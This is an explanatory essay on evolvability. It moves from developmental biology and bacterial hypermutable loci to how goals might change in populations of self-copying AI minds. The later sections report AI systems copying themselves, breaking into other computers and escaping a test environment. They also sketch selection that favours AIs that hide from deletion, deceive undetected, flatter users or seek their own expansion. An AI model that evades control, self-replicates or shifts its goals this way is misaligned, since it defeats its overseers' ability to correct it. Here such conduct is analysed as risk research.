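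Regulation is easiest to change when the link between a signal and its response is loose. Gerhart and Kirschner call this "weak regulatory linkage". The responding process can produce its whole output on its own but normally inhibits itself, and the signal only lifts the inhibition. In a vertebrate embryo, for example, a small group of cells called the organizer causes nearby cells to form the nervous system. The nearby cells can already form nervous tissue but hold themselves back with an inhibitory signal. The organizer secretes a few proteins that block this signal, rather than sending detailed instructions as biologists once thought.

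Evolution can easily move or replace a signal that carries little information. In some fish and reptiles, temperature or another environmental factor determines an animal's sex, while in other vertebrates chromosomes do. The machinery that responds to these signals is similar in all of them.

Loose links also make it harder to regulate only the right genes. Kirschner (2013), in *Beyond Darwin*, notes that a protein that regulates genes in animals may recognise a DNA sequence of only six letters. Mutation can easily create such a short site, but the same six letters occur hundreds of thousands of times in the genome, and only a few copies regulate anything. Cells therefore need extra components and energy to make regulation specific.

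Some core processes also adjust to changes in other parts of the body. As an embryo's limb grows, muscle cells move in and take up positions relative to the bone. Far more nerve fibres grow into the limb than it needs, and those that fail to reach a muscle shrink back. Cells that lack oxygen release signals that attract blood vessels. If a mutation lengthens the bones, as happened in the evolution of wings, the muscles, nerves and vessels can adjust to the new length without mutations of their own.

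The best experimental support for the theory comes from birds' beaks. A team led by Cliff Tabin compared two species of Galápagos finch, one with a large, nutcracker-like beak and the other with a small, forceps-like one. In the large-beaked species, the tissue that forms the beak produced the signalling protein Bmp earlier and in larger amounts. When the team added Bmp to the same tissue in chick embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the head properly. Extra calmodulin, another signalling protein, made chick beaks longer.

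So a change in one signal can produce a large and coordinated change in anatomy. But these experiments don't show how many mutations caused the differences between the finches' beaks, or how often changes in regulation are useful. The age of the core genes is weaker evidence for the theory, because genes that merely obstructed evolution would look just as old.

### Modularity and pleiotropy

One gene often affects several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. A thesis chapter, *Biological Evolvability*, gives the example of an enzyme that works in two chemical pathways. A mutation might improve one pathway but fatally damage the other, in which case selection removes it. If each pathway had its own gene for the enzyme, the two could evolve independently.

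Modularity limits this kind of interference. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) defines a module as a group of elements that interact mostly with one another. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (2026) distinguishes two forms of modularity. An organism has functional modularity if distinct units, such as organs, do distinct jobs, and variational modularity if most mutations affect only a few traits. One does not guarantee the other. The heart and the liver are separate organs, but the genome does not encode them in separate parts.

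Embryos gain some variational modularity by dividing into compartments, about 100 in an insect and perhaps 200 in a vertebrate. According to Gerhart and Kirschner, each compartment switches on its own few regulatory genes, which control which core processes are used there. Bone-forming cells make ribs in the chest but not in the neck because different regulatory genes are active in the two places. A mutation that affects regulation only in the chest can therefore change the ribs without affecting the neck, although both regions use the same genes to make bone.

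In some species, a single gene is the main site of change for a variable trait. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) lists *shavenbaby* for the pattern of tiny hairs on fruit flies, *Pitx1* for the pelvic spines of stickleback fish and *optix* for the wing patterns of *Heliconius* butterflies. In other species, the changes are scattered across many genes, as when the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* adapts to its human host.

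Hansen argued in 2003 that an organism with separate genes for every trait is not always the most evolvable. In *The relationship between pleiotropy and evolvability*, Pavlicev, Cheverud and Hansen point out that restricting pleiotropy also reduces the genetic variation of each trait, because fewer genes can then affect it.

Pavlicev and Hansen (2011), in *Genotype-Phenotype Maps Maximizing Evolvability*, put this argument into mathematical form. They measure conditional evolvability, which is roughly the variation available for changing one aspect of the phenotype while the others stay put. In a simple version with two traits, each gene raises a trait, lowers it or leaves it alone. If the traits have genetic variances *V*₁ and *V*₂ and covariance *C*, then

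average conditional evolvability = √(*V*₁*V*₂ − *C*²)

The table applies this formula to four genes, each of which adds one unit of variance to every trait it affects.

| Arrangement of the four genes | Variance of each trait | Covariance | Average conditional evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genes affect only the first trait, two only the second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All affect both traits, two in the same direction and two in opposite directions | 4 | 0 | 4 |
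| All affect both traits in the same direction | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The modular arrangement is better than the worst pleiotropic one but only half as good as the best. In the best arrangement, a gene that raises both traits can combine with one that raises the first and lowers the second. Their effects on the first trait add up, and their effects on the second cancel.

But each of these mutations disturbs the second trait when it occurs alone. If the organism cannot survive even a brief disturbance, selection will remove the first mutation before the other occurs, and separate genes for the two traits would be safer. Pavlicev and Hansen find that either a highly modular or a highly pleiotropic map can be best, depending on the mutation rate and on how strongly selection acts against change in each trait. The case for modularity is therefore strongest when one trait must stay almost constant.

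Altenberg argues that the supposed advantages of modularity depend on how well the variation a population produces matches the changes that selection favours. If the upper and lower halves of a beak varied independently, few of the resulting beaks would close properly. Bmp changes both halves together, so here pleiotropy is an advantage.

### Why selection would favour evolvability

A mutation that only increases evolvability is beneficial later, if at all. Wagner (2022) notes that selection on such future effects, which he calls "second order", works only under restrictive conditions.

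Gerhart and Kirschner largely avoid the difficulty by treating evolvability as a by-product of adaptable core processes, which help an animal cope with changing conditions during its lifetime. Modularity can also have a more immediate benefit. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected some simulated networks for performance alone and others for performance with a penalty for connections. The networks with the penalty became more modular and more evolvable, although the simulations did not reward evolvability itself.

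Selection might also favour evolvability directly by acting on whole lineages. If conditions keep changing, lineages that cannot adapt die out and more evolvable lineages replace them. Kirschner suggests that repeated mass extinctions may have had this effect, because the ability to vary may matter more than the ability to compete when a lineage reaches a new habitat. Researchers can impose the same kind of selection on bacteria.

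### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can switch by mutation between two forms. One makes large amounts of cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of a liquid. The other makes none and colonises the mat. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives the second form a place to grow, and the second form uses up oxygen, which favours cells that can reach the surface.

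Each round began with a single colony of one form. A lineage had six days to lose cellulose production by mutation or three days to regain it. The researchers then spread a sample on a plate and used one colony of the required form to start the next round. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. They ran four sets of eight lineages, called metapopulations, each descended from a single genotype. Without the replacements, all four would have died out early.

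Over three years, two of the four metapopulations lost the function of a DNA repair gene, which raised their mutation rates 300-fold and 350-fold across the genome. Their lineages became less likely to die out, but genes unrelated to cellulose also mutated faster. A third metapopulation died out at the 48th switch. In the fourth, the genome-wide mutation rate stayed the same, but one gene developed a hypermutable locus that eventually mutated about 10,000 times faster than the original sequence.

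That gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down a signalling molecule. If the enzyme fails, the molecule builds up and the cell starts making cellulose. Many mutations can disable the gene, but some cannot be repaired, and lineages with those mutations died out. The successful lineages came to rely on a mutation that is easy to reverse.

Near its start, the gene contains the seven letters GGTGCCC, followed by another GGTG. When the cell copies its DNA, the two strands sometimes separate and pair up again out of line, with one GGTG opposite the other. This slip can make the cell copy the seven-letter sequence twice. The seven extra letters shift all the later three-letter words of the gene, so the cell can no longer make a working enzyme and now produces cellulose.

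Another slip can remove the extra copy and restore the enzyme. Adding two more copies also restores it, because the 21 extra letters then make exactly seven three-letter words. More copies give the strands more ways to pair out of line, so the mutation rate rises. One extra copy made these slips about 150 times as frequent, and five extra copies made them more than 10,000 times as frequent. The same test at another place in the genome showed no significant increase.

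As changes in the number of copies became common, the extinction rate per switch fell from 26% to 10%. Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages with any other mutation. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 12.9), but there is clearly an advantage.

To reconstruct how the locus arose, Barnett and colleagues put 548 mutations in order. The early ones were spread over many genes, and many lineages reached genetic dead ends. In the lineage that took over, 24 mutations had accumulated in or just before the crucial gene by the 41st switch. Each caused a switch, so each had an immediate benefit. Some weakened the enzyme, and later ones compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as the original bacterium did. Frequent reading makes DNA more prone to mutation,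 and the slips became three times as frequent before the gene had any extra copy. Selection among lineages then determined which ones survived. Because the mutations did not have to spread through their future benefits alone, the result is easier to reconcile with Wagner's argument about second-order selection.

The mutation rate rose further in a stricter experiment. Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a genotype with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to make the next one. The survivors had gained copies instead. After ten switches, lineages had an average of eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

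The hypermutable locus had another, unexpected benefit. When a change in the number of copies stopped the bacteria from making cellulose, 21% of the switches came with another mutation elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6% of switches caused by other mutations. Cells that switch early probably have more time to acquire and spread other improvements before the round ends. Two of these additional mutations together raised the fitness of the mat-forming cells by about 40%.

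Only one of the four metapopulations evolved a hypermutable locus, whereas two evolved faster mutation across the genome, so the experiment shows that such a locus can evolve, but not that it usually does. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions "contrived" because they strictly enforced the selection among lineages. They expect disease-causing bacteria to face similar conditions when passing from host to host and evading the immune system. Many of these bacteria have hypermutable loci with short repeats like the one in the experiment, often in genes that affect how the cell interacts with its surroundings.

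### Rapid mutation within one body

Vertebrates use rapid local mutation to fight infections. White blood cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that attach to invaders. During an infection, an enzyme mutates the parts of a B cell's antibody genes that determine what the antibody binds to. These parts gain roughly one mutation per thousand DNA letters at each cell division, about a million times the usual rate. B cells whose antibodies bind the invader better receive signals to survive and multiply, while most of the others die.

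Gerhart and Kirschner class adaptive immunity, like nerve growth in a developing limb, as an exploratory process, which produces many variants and keeps the few that work. The part of an antibody that recruits the rest of the immune system largely escapes mutation, so an antibody with a new target can still work with the rest of the system.

The mutations also stay in the B cells. Eggs and sperm carry the original antibody genes, so each generation starts from the unmutated version. But the enzyme sometimes mutates other genes, which contributes to some cancers of B cells.

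### Familiar and unfamiliar challenges

The bacteria's hypermutable locus reflects the two demands they repeatedly faced in the past, so the title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), is an overstatement. A repeat that switches cellulose production on and off would be of little direct use against a different kind of demand. Barnett and colleagues suggest that several such loci together might help in new situations by producing new combinations of traits, but they did not test this.

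*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) compared how digital organisms adapt to familiar and new environments. The organisms had genomes of 100 instructions and evolved for about 30,000 generations. Two environments rewarded opposing sets of logical tasks, so success in one meant failure in the other. The environment stayed constant for some populations, while for others it switched every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average, or changed at random.

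Kumawat and colleagues then took the most common genotype from each population and made every possible mutant with one or two changes, more than three million per genotype. They counted the mutants that were perfectly adapted to the other environment. The median count was about 45,800 after switches every 30 generations and 4,556 after switches every 300, but only 16 after random changes and 1 after evolution in one of the constant environments.

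The populations that switched every 30 generations had settled near a boundary between the two phenotypes, much like the genotypes near the edge in Ikeda and colleagues' model. Genotypes with the most alternatives nearby did not have significantly fewer mutants that kept the old phenotype. No part of these genomes mutated faster than the rest, so only the effects of mutations had changed.

In a second experiment, the mutation rate could evolve too. It started at 0.001 per instruction and stayed at about 0.0009 when the environment switched every 30 generations, but fell to about 0.000007 when the environment stayed constant. The researchers then moved organisms from both experiments into an environment with 127 new tasks. Those that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate did about equally well whatever their history, so being able to mutate easily to the old alternative gave them no measurable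 advantage.

When mutation rates had evolved, descendants of organisms from the 30-generation regime acquired a median of about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor's descendants and 18 for those from the 3-generation regime. Giving these evolved mutation rates to organisms from the fixed-rate experiment reproduced the differences.

In these organisms, the arrangement of nearby phenotypes sped adaptation to familiar environments, while a high mutation rate sped adaptation to new ones. But a higher mutation rate throughout the genome also puts at risk the parts an organism must keep fixed. Concentrating variation in certain parts avoids that risk only if those turn out to be the parts that need to change.

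The simulation leaves out some ways around this problem. Its organisms cannot sense their environment, whereas many real organisms can adjust to changed conditions within their lifetimes. The opposing rewards also kept generalists that could do well in both environments from evolving.

### What conserved parts rule out

Conserved parts also limit what can evolve later. Gerhart and Kirschner accept that the core processes are "constrained in their own change", even if they make other changes easier. An improvement to a core process may never evolve if the first step towards it is lethal. As other traits come to depend on a process, more things can go wrong when it changes, so a part may stay fixed because it is hard to replace, even if a better one is possible.

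Animals of the same phylum, the broad group that shares a body plan, have evolved very different eggs and adult bodies, but their embryos' map of compartments has stayed much the same. The embryos look most alike when the compartments appear, between the egg and adult stages. Gerhart and Kirschner think the map frees the earlier and later stages to vary. It may also prevent the evolution of bodies that would need a different map.

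Core processes can still gain new parts. Early vertebrates evolved adaptive immunity, the proteins that form bone, and the migrating cells that build much of the face. These mostly added to older processes rather than replacing them, and they have since become conserved too.

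## What plays the part of mutation among AI minds

Organisms get new heritable variation from mutation. A population of AI minds would also need a source of heritable change to innovate, and the same source could alter the minds' goals. The three candidate sources are copying errors, changes from learning, and deliberate redesign of successors.

An AI mind can pass on more kinds of information than an organism can. Much of a current system's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also list prompts (standing written instructions), memories, tools, program code and adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights. They cite work on Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. If such an agent copied itself in full, the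 copies would start with its revisions.

| Source of change | How often | Random? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying faults | Almost never, with error correction | Yes | Yes, by comparison with intact copies |
| Learning | Continually, in any mind that keeps learning | No, though its effect on goals may be hard to predict | Yes, from a saved version, but the mind loses what it has learned since |
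| Redesign | Whenever the population builds a new version | No, though designers may try out random variants | Yes, as long as the old version survives and someone can still replace the new one |

### Copying with almost no errors

Suppose a computer copies a bit, a single 0 or 1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.01. That would be a very poor computer, but it could still copy reliably by making three copies and taking the majority value. The vote fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

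3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. A vote over five copies fails about once in 100,000, and a vote over seven about once in 3 million. With 19 copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in a trillion is below one in a thousand. A population that voted at every generation could therefore pass on a billion-bit description of its goals a thousand times and probably never change a bit.

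Some error-correcting codes are more efficient than repetition. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether advanced AI could preserve an institution's values for millions of years. They point out that for long messages, these codes can make errors as rare as desired while multiplying the storage by only a small constant. Ordinary hardware is already so reliable that few applications need such measures.

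A mind also has to compute, and a fault in one step can spoil all the later ones. The simplest protection is to split the computation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware, and pass on the most common result. For a computation of *w* steps to remain as reliable as a short one, the failure rate per step has to fall in proportion to 1/*w*. Since that rate falls exponentially with the number of copies, the number of copies only has to grow in proportion to log *w*. Reliable computation of *w* steps therefore takes about *w* log *w* steps, a result that Finnveden and colleagues take from von Neumann and Pippenger. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the number of copies needed for each step.

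These calculations assume that faults strike the copies independently. If a single event, such as a power surge, corrupts every copy once in a thousand times, no number of copies can bring the failure rate below one in a thousand. Storing copies far apart protects against earthquakes and fires, but not against a flaw in a copying program that every site uses.

Error correction also differs from mutational robustness, because it restores a changed sequence, whereas a robust RNA molecule keeps its shape despite the change. Engineers can also design a machine so that any uncorrected change stops it from reproducing. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe doing this with a checksum, a number calculated from the machine's instructions, which prevents the machine from building copies if the instructions have changed. In the terms used for RNA, this machine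 has a robustness of 0, because none of its neighbours works, and so it has no neutral network. Freitas and Merkle recommend such designs because they consider evolvability dangerous in machines meant for manufacturing.

### Exact copying and the end of neutral drift

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that things can copy themselves and compete for limited resources without evolving to any important extent. He based the argument on Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

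change in average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait)

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average, and covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If half a population has a trait and leaves 10% more offspring than average, and the other half leaves 10% fewer, the covariance between the trait and relative fitness is 0.05. The share with the trait then rises by that amount in one generation, from 50% to 55%. If all members are exact copies, the trait does not vary, so the covariance is zero and the trait's average does not change, however strong the competition.

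Yudkowsky was writing about microscopic machines, but the equation applies to anything that copies itself. He endorsed a proposal to encrypt the machines' instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble all the instructions. He also argued that the remaining differences could be too small to matter. In his example, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a fault reduces this to 999.99999 seconds. If one machine in a million started with this fault, the faster variant would need about two billion generations to become half the population. But 80 doublings turn one machine into about 10²⁴, so the machines would run out of material long before then. Evolution could continue only if many of them kept dying and making room for others.

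Encryption does not prevent faults that arise outside the instructions. A badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same defect, even if the blueprint is intact. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, proteins that pass their altered shape to other proteins, but doubts that many of them would make a machine copy itself faster. Among AI minds, the equivalent might be a habit or message that spreads between minds without changing their protected files.

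The conditions he lists are for evolving complex adaptations, but a single step of selection can matter without them. A reader of his essay gave the example of a machine that has lost the circuit preventing it from copying itself. Its descendants could take over without evolving anything new. Similarly, Freitas and Merkle call replicators that copy themselves exactly "units of selection" but not "units of evolution".

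Goals could spread in the same way. Suppose an AI population contains two goals, both copied perfectly, and minds with the rarer one make 1% more copies per generation. The rarer goal could go from one mind in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations. Exact copying therefore keeps a population's goals fixed only if all the minds start with the same goals.

Exact copying also ends neutral drift. In the model of Draghi and colleagues, no new adaptable genotypes arise when the mutation rate is zero. An RNA population that copied itself exactly would never leave its starting sequences, however large the neutral network around them. Through neutral drift, a population can reach new variants without anyone having to know what will be useful. An AI population that copies itself exactly cannot do this, so its novelty has to come from learning or design.

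Random change could be reintroduced deliberately by adding noise to an AI's weights. Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable regimes might become permanent, suggests doing this to an AI that has imposed such a regime. The group expects the noise to make the AI less capable in most cases. That loss is acceptable if the aim is to weaken an AI dictator, but it makes noise a poor substitute for neutral drift, which leaves the working phenotype intact.

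### Learning can change goals without any fault

Error correction ensures that a mind stores its data and runs its programs correctly. But a program that runs correctly can still change what the mind pursues, as Finnveden and colleagues concede. An AI that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its goals form a separate component, this learning might not affect them. But human values seem to be spread over many intuitions and habits of thought, and if the same is true of AI minds, some of what they learn could shift their goals. Finnveden and colleagues think such goal drift might be exceptionally rare, but say it is hard to be confident of this.

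Goals also depend on concepts, which learning can change. Suppose an AI has the goal of preserving democracy and encounters a country where citizens let AI advisers cast their votes. It has to decide whether this is still democracy. If it decides that it is, it may defend an arrangement it would once have opposed, even though its stored goal is intact and it has made no computing error.

This could be goal drift or a sensible application of the old goal to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of goal drift:

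- The mind's new wishes plainly contradict a clear statement of the original goal.
- An earlier version of the mind, given a short and accurate summary of the new wishes, is confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- The mind's judgment depends on something it considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

None of these would settle every case. A less informed version may reject a conclusion only because it does not know the relevant facts.

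Majority voting protects against learned changes only if they are independent. If each mind has a 1% chance of changing its goals in a given period, and the changes are unrelated, a vote of five minds goes wrong in about one period in 100,000, just as it does with bits. But minds that learn from the same world may all change in the same direction. If a new argument persuades nine minds in ten, the vote will almost always favour the new goal. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend voting only against changes that are effectively random.

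Identical minds can also develop different values. Shulman, writing about emulations (computer simulations of particular human brains), notes the common fear that copies will change their values after different experiences. If the changed copies then copy themselves, the population has heritable variation in its goals, even without copying errors.

The simple form of Price's equation assumes that offspring resemble their parents apart from chance differences, so it needs an extra term for changes that happen without selection. Yudkowsky gives the example of better nutrition, which can make a whole population taller. Learning could similarly change the goals of a whole AI population, even if every mind made the same number of copies. So even if exact copying prevents selection, goals could still change.

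Learning tends to favour what has worked, so the changes it produces are not random in the way mutations are. But a mind that is learning to do a job better may change its goals without trying to. That change is as unplanned as a mutation, and it may recur in every mind that learns the same job.

### Redesign is fast in any direction

Redesign resembles mutation least, because designers choose changes for their expected effects. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly populations adapt through selection alone, inherited learning, and deliberate search.

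In their model, individuals choose between two actions. In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability *p* and the second succeeds otherwise, for everyone at once. Those who choose the wrong action leave no offspring. A lineage inherits *f*, the share of its members who choose the first action. A lineage whose members all choose the same action dies out the first time it fails, so it pays to spread the risk, and growth is fastest when *f* equals *p*. The growth lost by any other choice is

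growth regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

When the environment changes, *p* takes a new value and the population must adapt. Under selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if few individuals already have the right behaviour. With inherited learning, the time no longer depends on how many already have it, because lineages can move towards the right behaviour themselves. In the third version, agents also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Lo and Zhao prove that this version adapts fastest and selection alone slowest, provided that learning is effective enough. More variants always speed adaptation, though on hard problems the gain approaches a limit.

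The same speed is harmful if the agents evaluate their variants by the wrong standard. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and a lineage starts at *f* = 0.5, where its growth regret is about 0.08. If its evaluator gives the highest score to 0.9, the lineage moves past 0.7 and settles near 0.9, where its regret is about 0.15. Its score improves throughout, but it ends up growing more slowly than at the start. Lo and Zhao prove that generating more variants only speeds up convergence on the wrong target. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

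Their model is about behaviour rather than goals, but a population redesigning its members would face a similar problem because it would need to test whether a successor shares its goals. If the test is slightly wrong, designers will favour successors that pass it over those that have the right goals, and a larger search will sooner find successors that pass without them. A vote can remove copying faults because they are scattered, but it would not remove the errors from a flawed test, which pushes every generation in the same direction.

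One way to limit this risk would be to finish the redesign before the population spreads. The population could then multiply only as locked copies, which are identical to their parent in the respects that matter, here including their design. It would face only the few dangerous steps of the redesign, but after the last one, anything new would have to come from learning.

### Whether AI populations will evolve by selection

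Learning and redesign can supply heritable variation even when copying is exact. Biologists, AI researchers and philosophers disagree about whether natural selection will act on it. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels describe two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans decide which AI systems reproduce and by what standard. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without anyone imposing it. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as it has even in very simple digital worlds. They argue that current trends are moving AI towards this scenario.

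They also warn that imperfect control selects for AIs that can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This can happen quickly. Suppose each attempt to delete self-copying AIs removes 99% of ordinary ones but only 90% of those good at hiding, and the survivors multiply until the population recovers. The ratio of hiders to ordinary AIs rises tenfold each round. If hiders start as one in a million, they make up half the population after six rounds. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the team's conclusion that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete.

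The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees the danger is real but thinks it is further away. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he and Simon Friederich compared AI development to the domestication of animals and wrote that AIs that "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could gravely endanger society. His essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that today's systems are still thoroughly domesticated. He condensed it into a letter to the journal that had published Müller and colleagues.

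The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. It can improve the agents' ability to write code, including their own code. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that humans chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring, so the process is closer to corn breeding than to evolution in the wild.

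They also disagree about what happens when many people can copy and modify a model. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because users, hobbyists and criminals all select for different things. Boudry answers that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. When someone breeds an AI for fraud, Boudry attributes the harm to that person's intentions, not to blind evolution.

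Müller and colleagues argue more convincingly that farmers mostly chose traits such as fur colour or milk yield, which did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. Boudry counters that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is weak evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

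In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs in one situation in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 random tests. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

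Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders did not understand genetics either. He also argued that deception in a deployed AI only appears to be deception, since nothing about the AI's future copies depends on deceiving anyone. But in his earlier essay he says that companies retrain models that seem deceptive. This selects against deception the companies notice, so it could favour deception they miss.

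A reader of the later essay pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts against the claim that current AI systems are fully under control. It doesn't show that they are evolving, which would require them to leave copies with lasting heritable differences. Rana and Singh propose that regulators check for this by asking whether a system can "become a lineage".

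Whether selection is blind matters less for the stability of goals. Price's equation has no term for who does the selecting. If customers keep the AI minds that flatter them, flattery spreads even though humans are in charge. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans decide which AI lineages receive computing resources, and still treats the process as evolution. But human breeders, unlike blind selection, can notice an unwanted trait and start selecting against it.

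A more sweeping argument is that no one, human or machine, could ever fully contain selection. Any AI that maintains itself has to replace worn-out hardware, and no two parts are exactly alike. Variants that happen to cause more copies of themselves to be built will become more common, whatever the AI intends. Even a single AI would then be a population of parts. A controller can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but it has nothing to compare the effects of learned code with in a changing world, and it cannot predict them all. Over time, on this view, selection would favour whatever sustains the hardware, even at the expense of human life.

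This argument is right that error correction cannot recognise a harmful effect of correct code, and that any heritable difference in reproduction produces some selection. But it does not establish how strong that selection is, and selection that is impossible to eliminate may still be too weak to matter. A slightly unusual chip does not pass on its differences if the factory builds the next one from a protected blueprint. A controller also has ample time to find a variant that needs two billion generations to spread.

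Differences that arise through learning could be much larger than differences between chips, and copies could inherit them directly. Suppose one mind in a million learned to value its own expansion, passed this goal on, and so made 10% more copies per generation than the others. If nobody intervened, its descendants would make up half the population after about 145 generations, which is less than five months at one generation a day.

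## Does the biological result carry over to goals?

A population of AI minds could stop new goals from spreading by allowing no differences among its members, but identical minds would discover less. Research on neutral networks suggests a more hopeful possibility, which has four steps:

1. Many different minds can share one goal.
2. Small changes connect these minds, so a population can move between them without losing the goal on the way.
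3. The minds differ in what they can learn or invent next.
4. A population spread over many of them can therefore keep its goal and still explore.

Biologists have tested the first three steps for RNA shapes, and Wagner found that a more robust shape tends to border on a greater number of other shapes. For minds, all four steps are inferences by analogy. Experiments on neural networks test parts of the argument, but they measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, which is only a rough stand-in for a goal.

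### Innovation replaces the robust trait

When an RNA population finds a useful new shape, the new shape replaces the old one. If we substitute goals for shapes, Wagner's result would imply that the more kinds of minds share a goal, the more other goals are one small change away. Taken literally, the analogy predicts that a population of such minds would be good at finding new goals.

Robustness would still make losing the goal rarer. Suppose 1,000 minds each undergo one small change. If 98% of changes preserve the goal, 20 minds end up with a different one, compared with 200 if only 80% do. But those 20 may each have a different goal, while the 200 may share just a few. The variety matters because one goal that leads to faster copying is enough to displace the original. A robust goal could therefore last longer on average and still have more possible replacements.

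The hopeful argument requires minds whose goal stays the same while their abilities vary. Organisms do something similar by concentrating variation in some of their parts, such as hypermutable loci. Whether AI minds could do the same depends largely on whether a change in ability also changes the goal.

### A grid of minds

In a simple example, sixteen minds sit on a four-by-four grid, and a small change moves a mind one square up, down, left or right. The row determines which of four abilities a mind has. Each mind also has one of two goals, X or Y. We can assign the goals using an independent map, where the goal depends only on the column, or a coupled map, where it depends on both the column and the row. In both maps, eight minds have goal X and eight have goal Y.

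| Ability (row) | Independent map: goals in columns 1 to 4 | Coupled map: goals in columns 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X X Y Y | X X X X |
| 2 | X X Y Y | X X X Y |
| 3 | X X Y Y | X Y Y Y |
| 4 | X X Y Y | Y Y Y Y |

Suppose a population starts with ability 1 and goal X, and selection removes every mind that acquires goal Y. In the independent map, the population can reach all four abilities, because no move up or down changes the goal. In the coupled map, it can reach abilities 2 and 3 but never 4, because no mind combines ability 4 with goal X. Of the eight moves that take a mind with goal X to the next ability, four change its goal. If selection instead kept only minds with ability 4, regardless of goal, all of them would have goal Y.

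Neutral drift gives limited help in the coupled map. A mind in the fourth column of the top row loses its goal if it moves straight down. If it first moves one square left, which affects neither trait, it can gain ability 2 safely, and from the first column it can go on to ability 3. A population spread along the top row has minds in all these positions, as the hopeful argument requires, but no amount of spreading gives it ability 4.

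In the independent map, neutral drift adds nothing, because every column offers the same abilities. The population can explore freely only because the two traits are separate, and a single mind could do the same. The population still needs a check on goals, because a sideways move from the second column to the third changes the goal without affecting ability, and selection for ability alone would not detect the change.

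### Paths between equally good networks

In a neural network, the weights correspond to the genotype and the network's behaviour to the phenotype. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its training data. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues reported low-loss paths between solutions reached by training a network from different random starting points, a property called mode connectivity. Researchers had once expected regions of high loss to separate these solutions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that it is a misnomer to call the solutions local optima.

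The early evidence was weaker than it looked. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' code restricted their method to solutions that were already close together. When Tian and colleagues ran Draxler's method four times on an image classifier, the highest loss along the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 and a well-trained one about 0.01, so these paths passed through networks that performed rather poorly.

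Their own method moves one layer of the network slightly towards the destination, retrains the network briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeats. It consistently found paths in many kinds of image classifier, and in one of them the loss never rose above 0.006.

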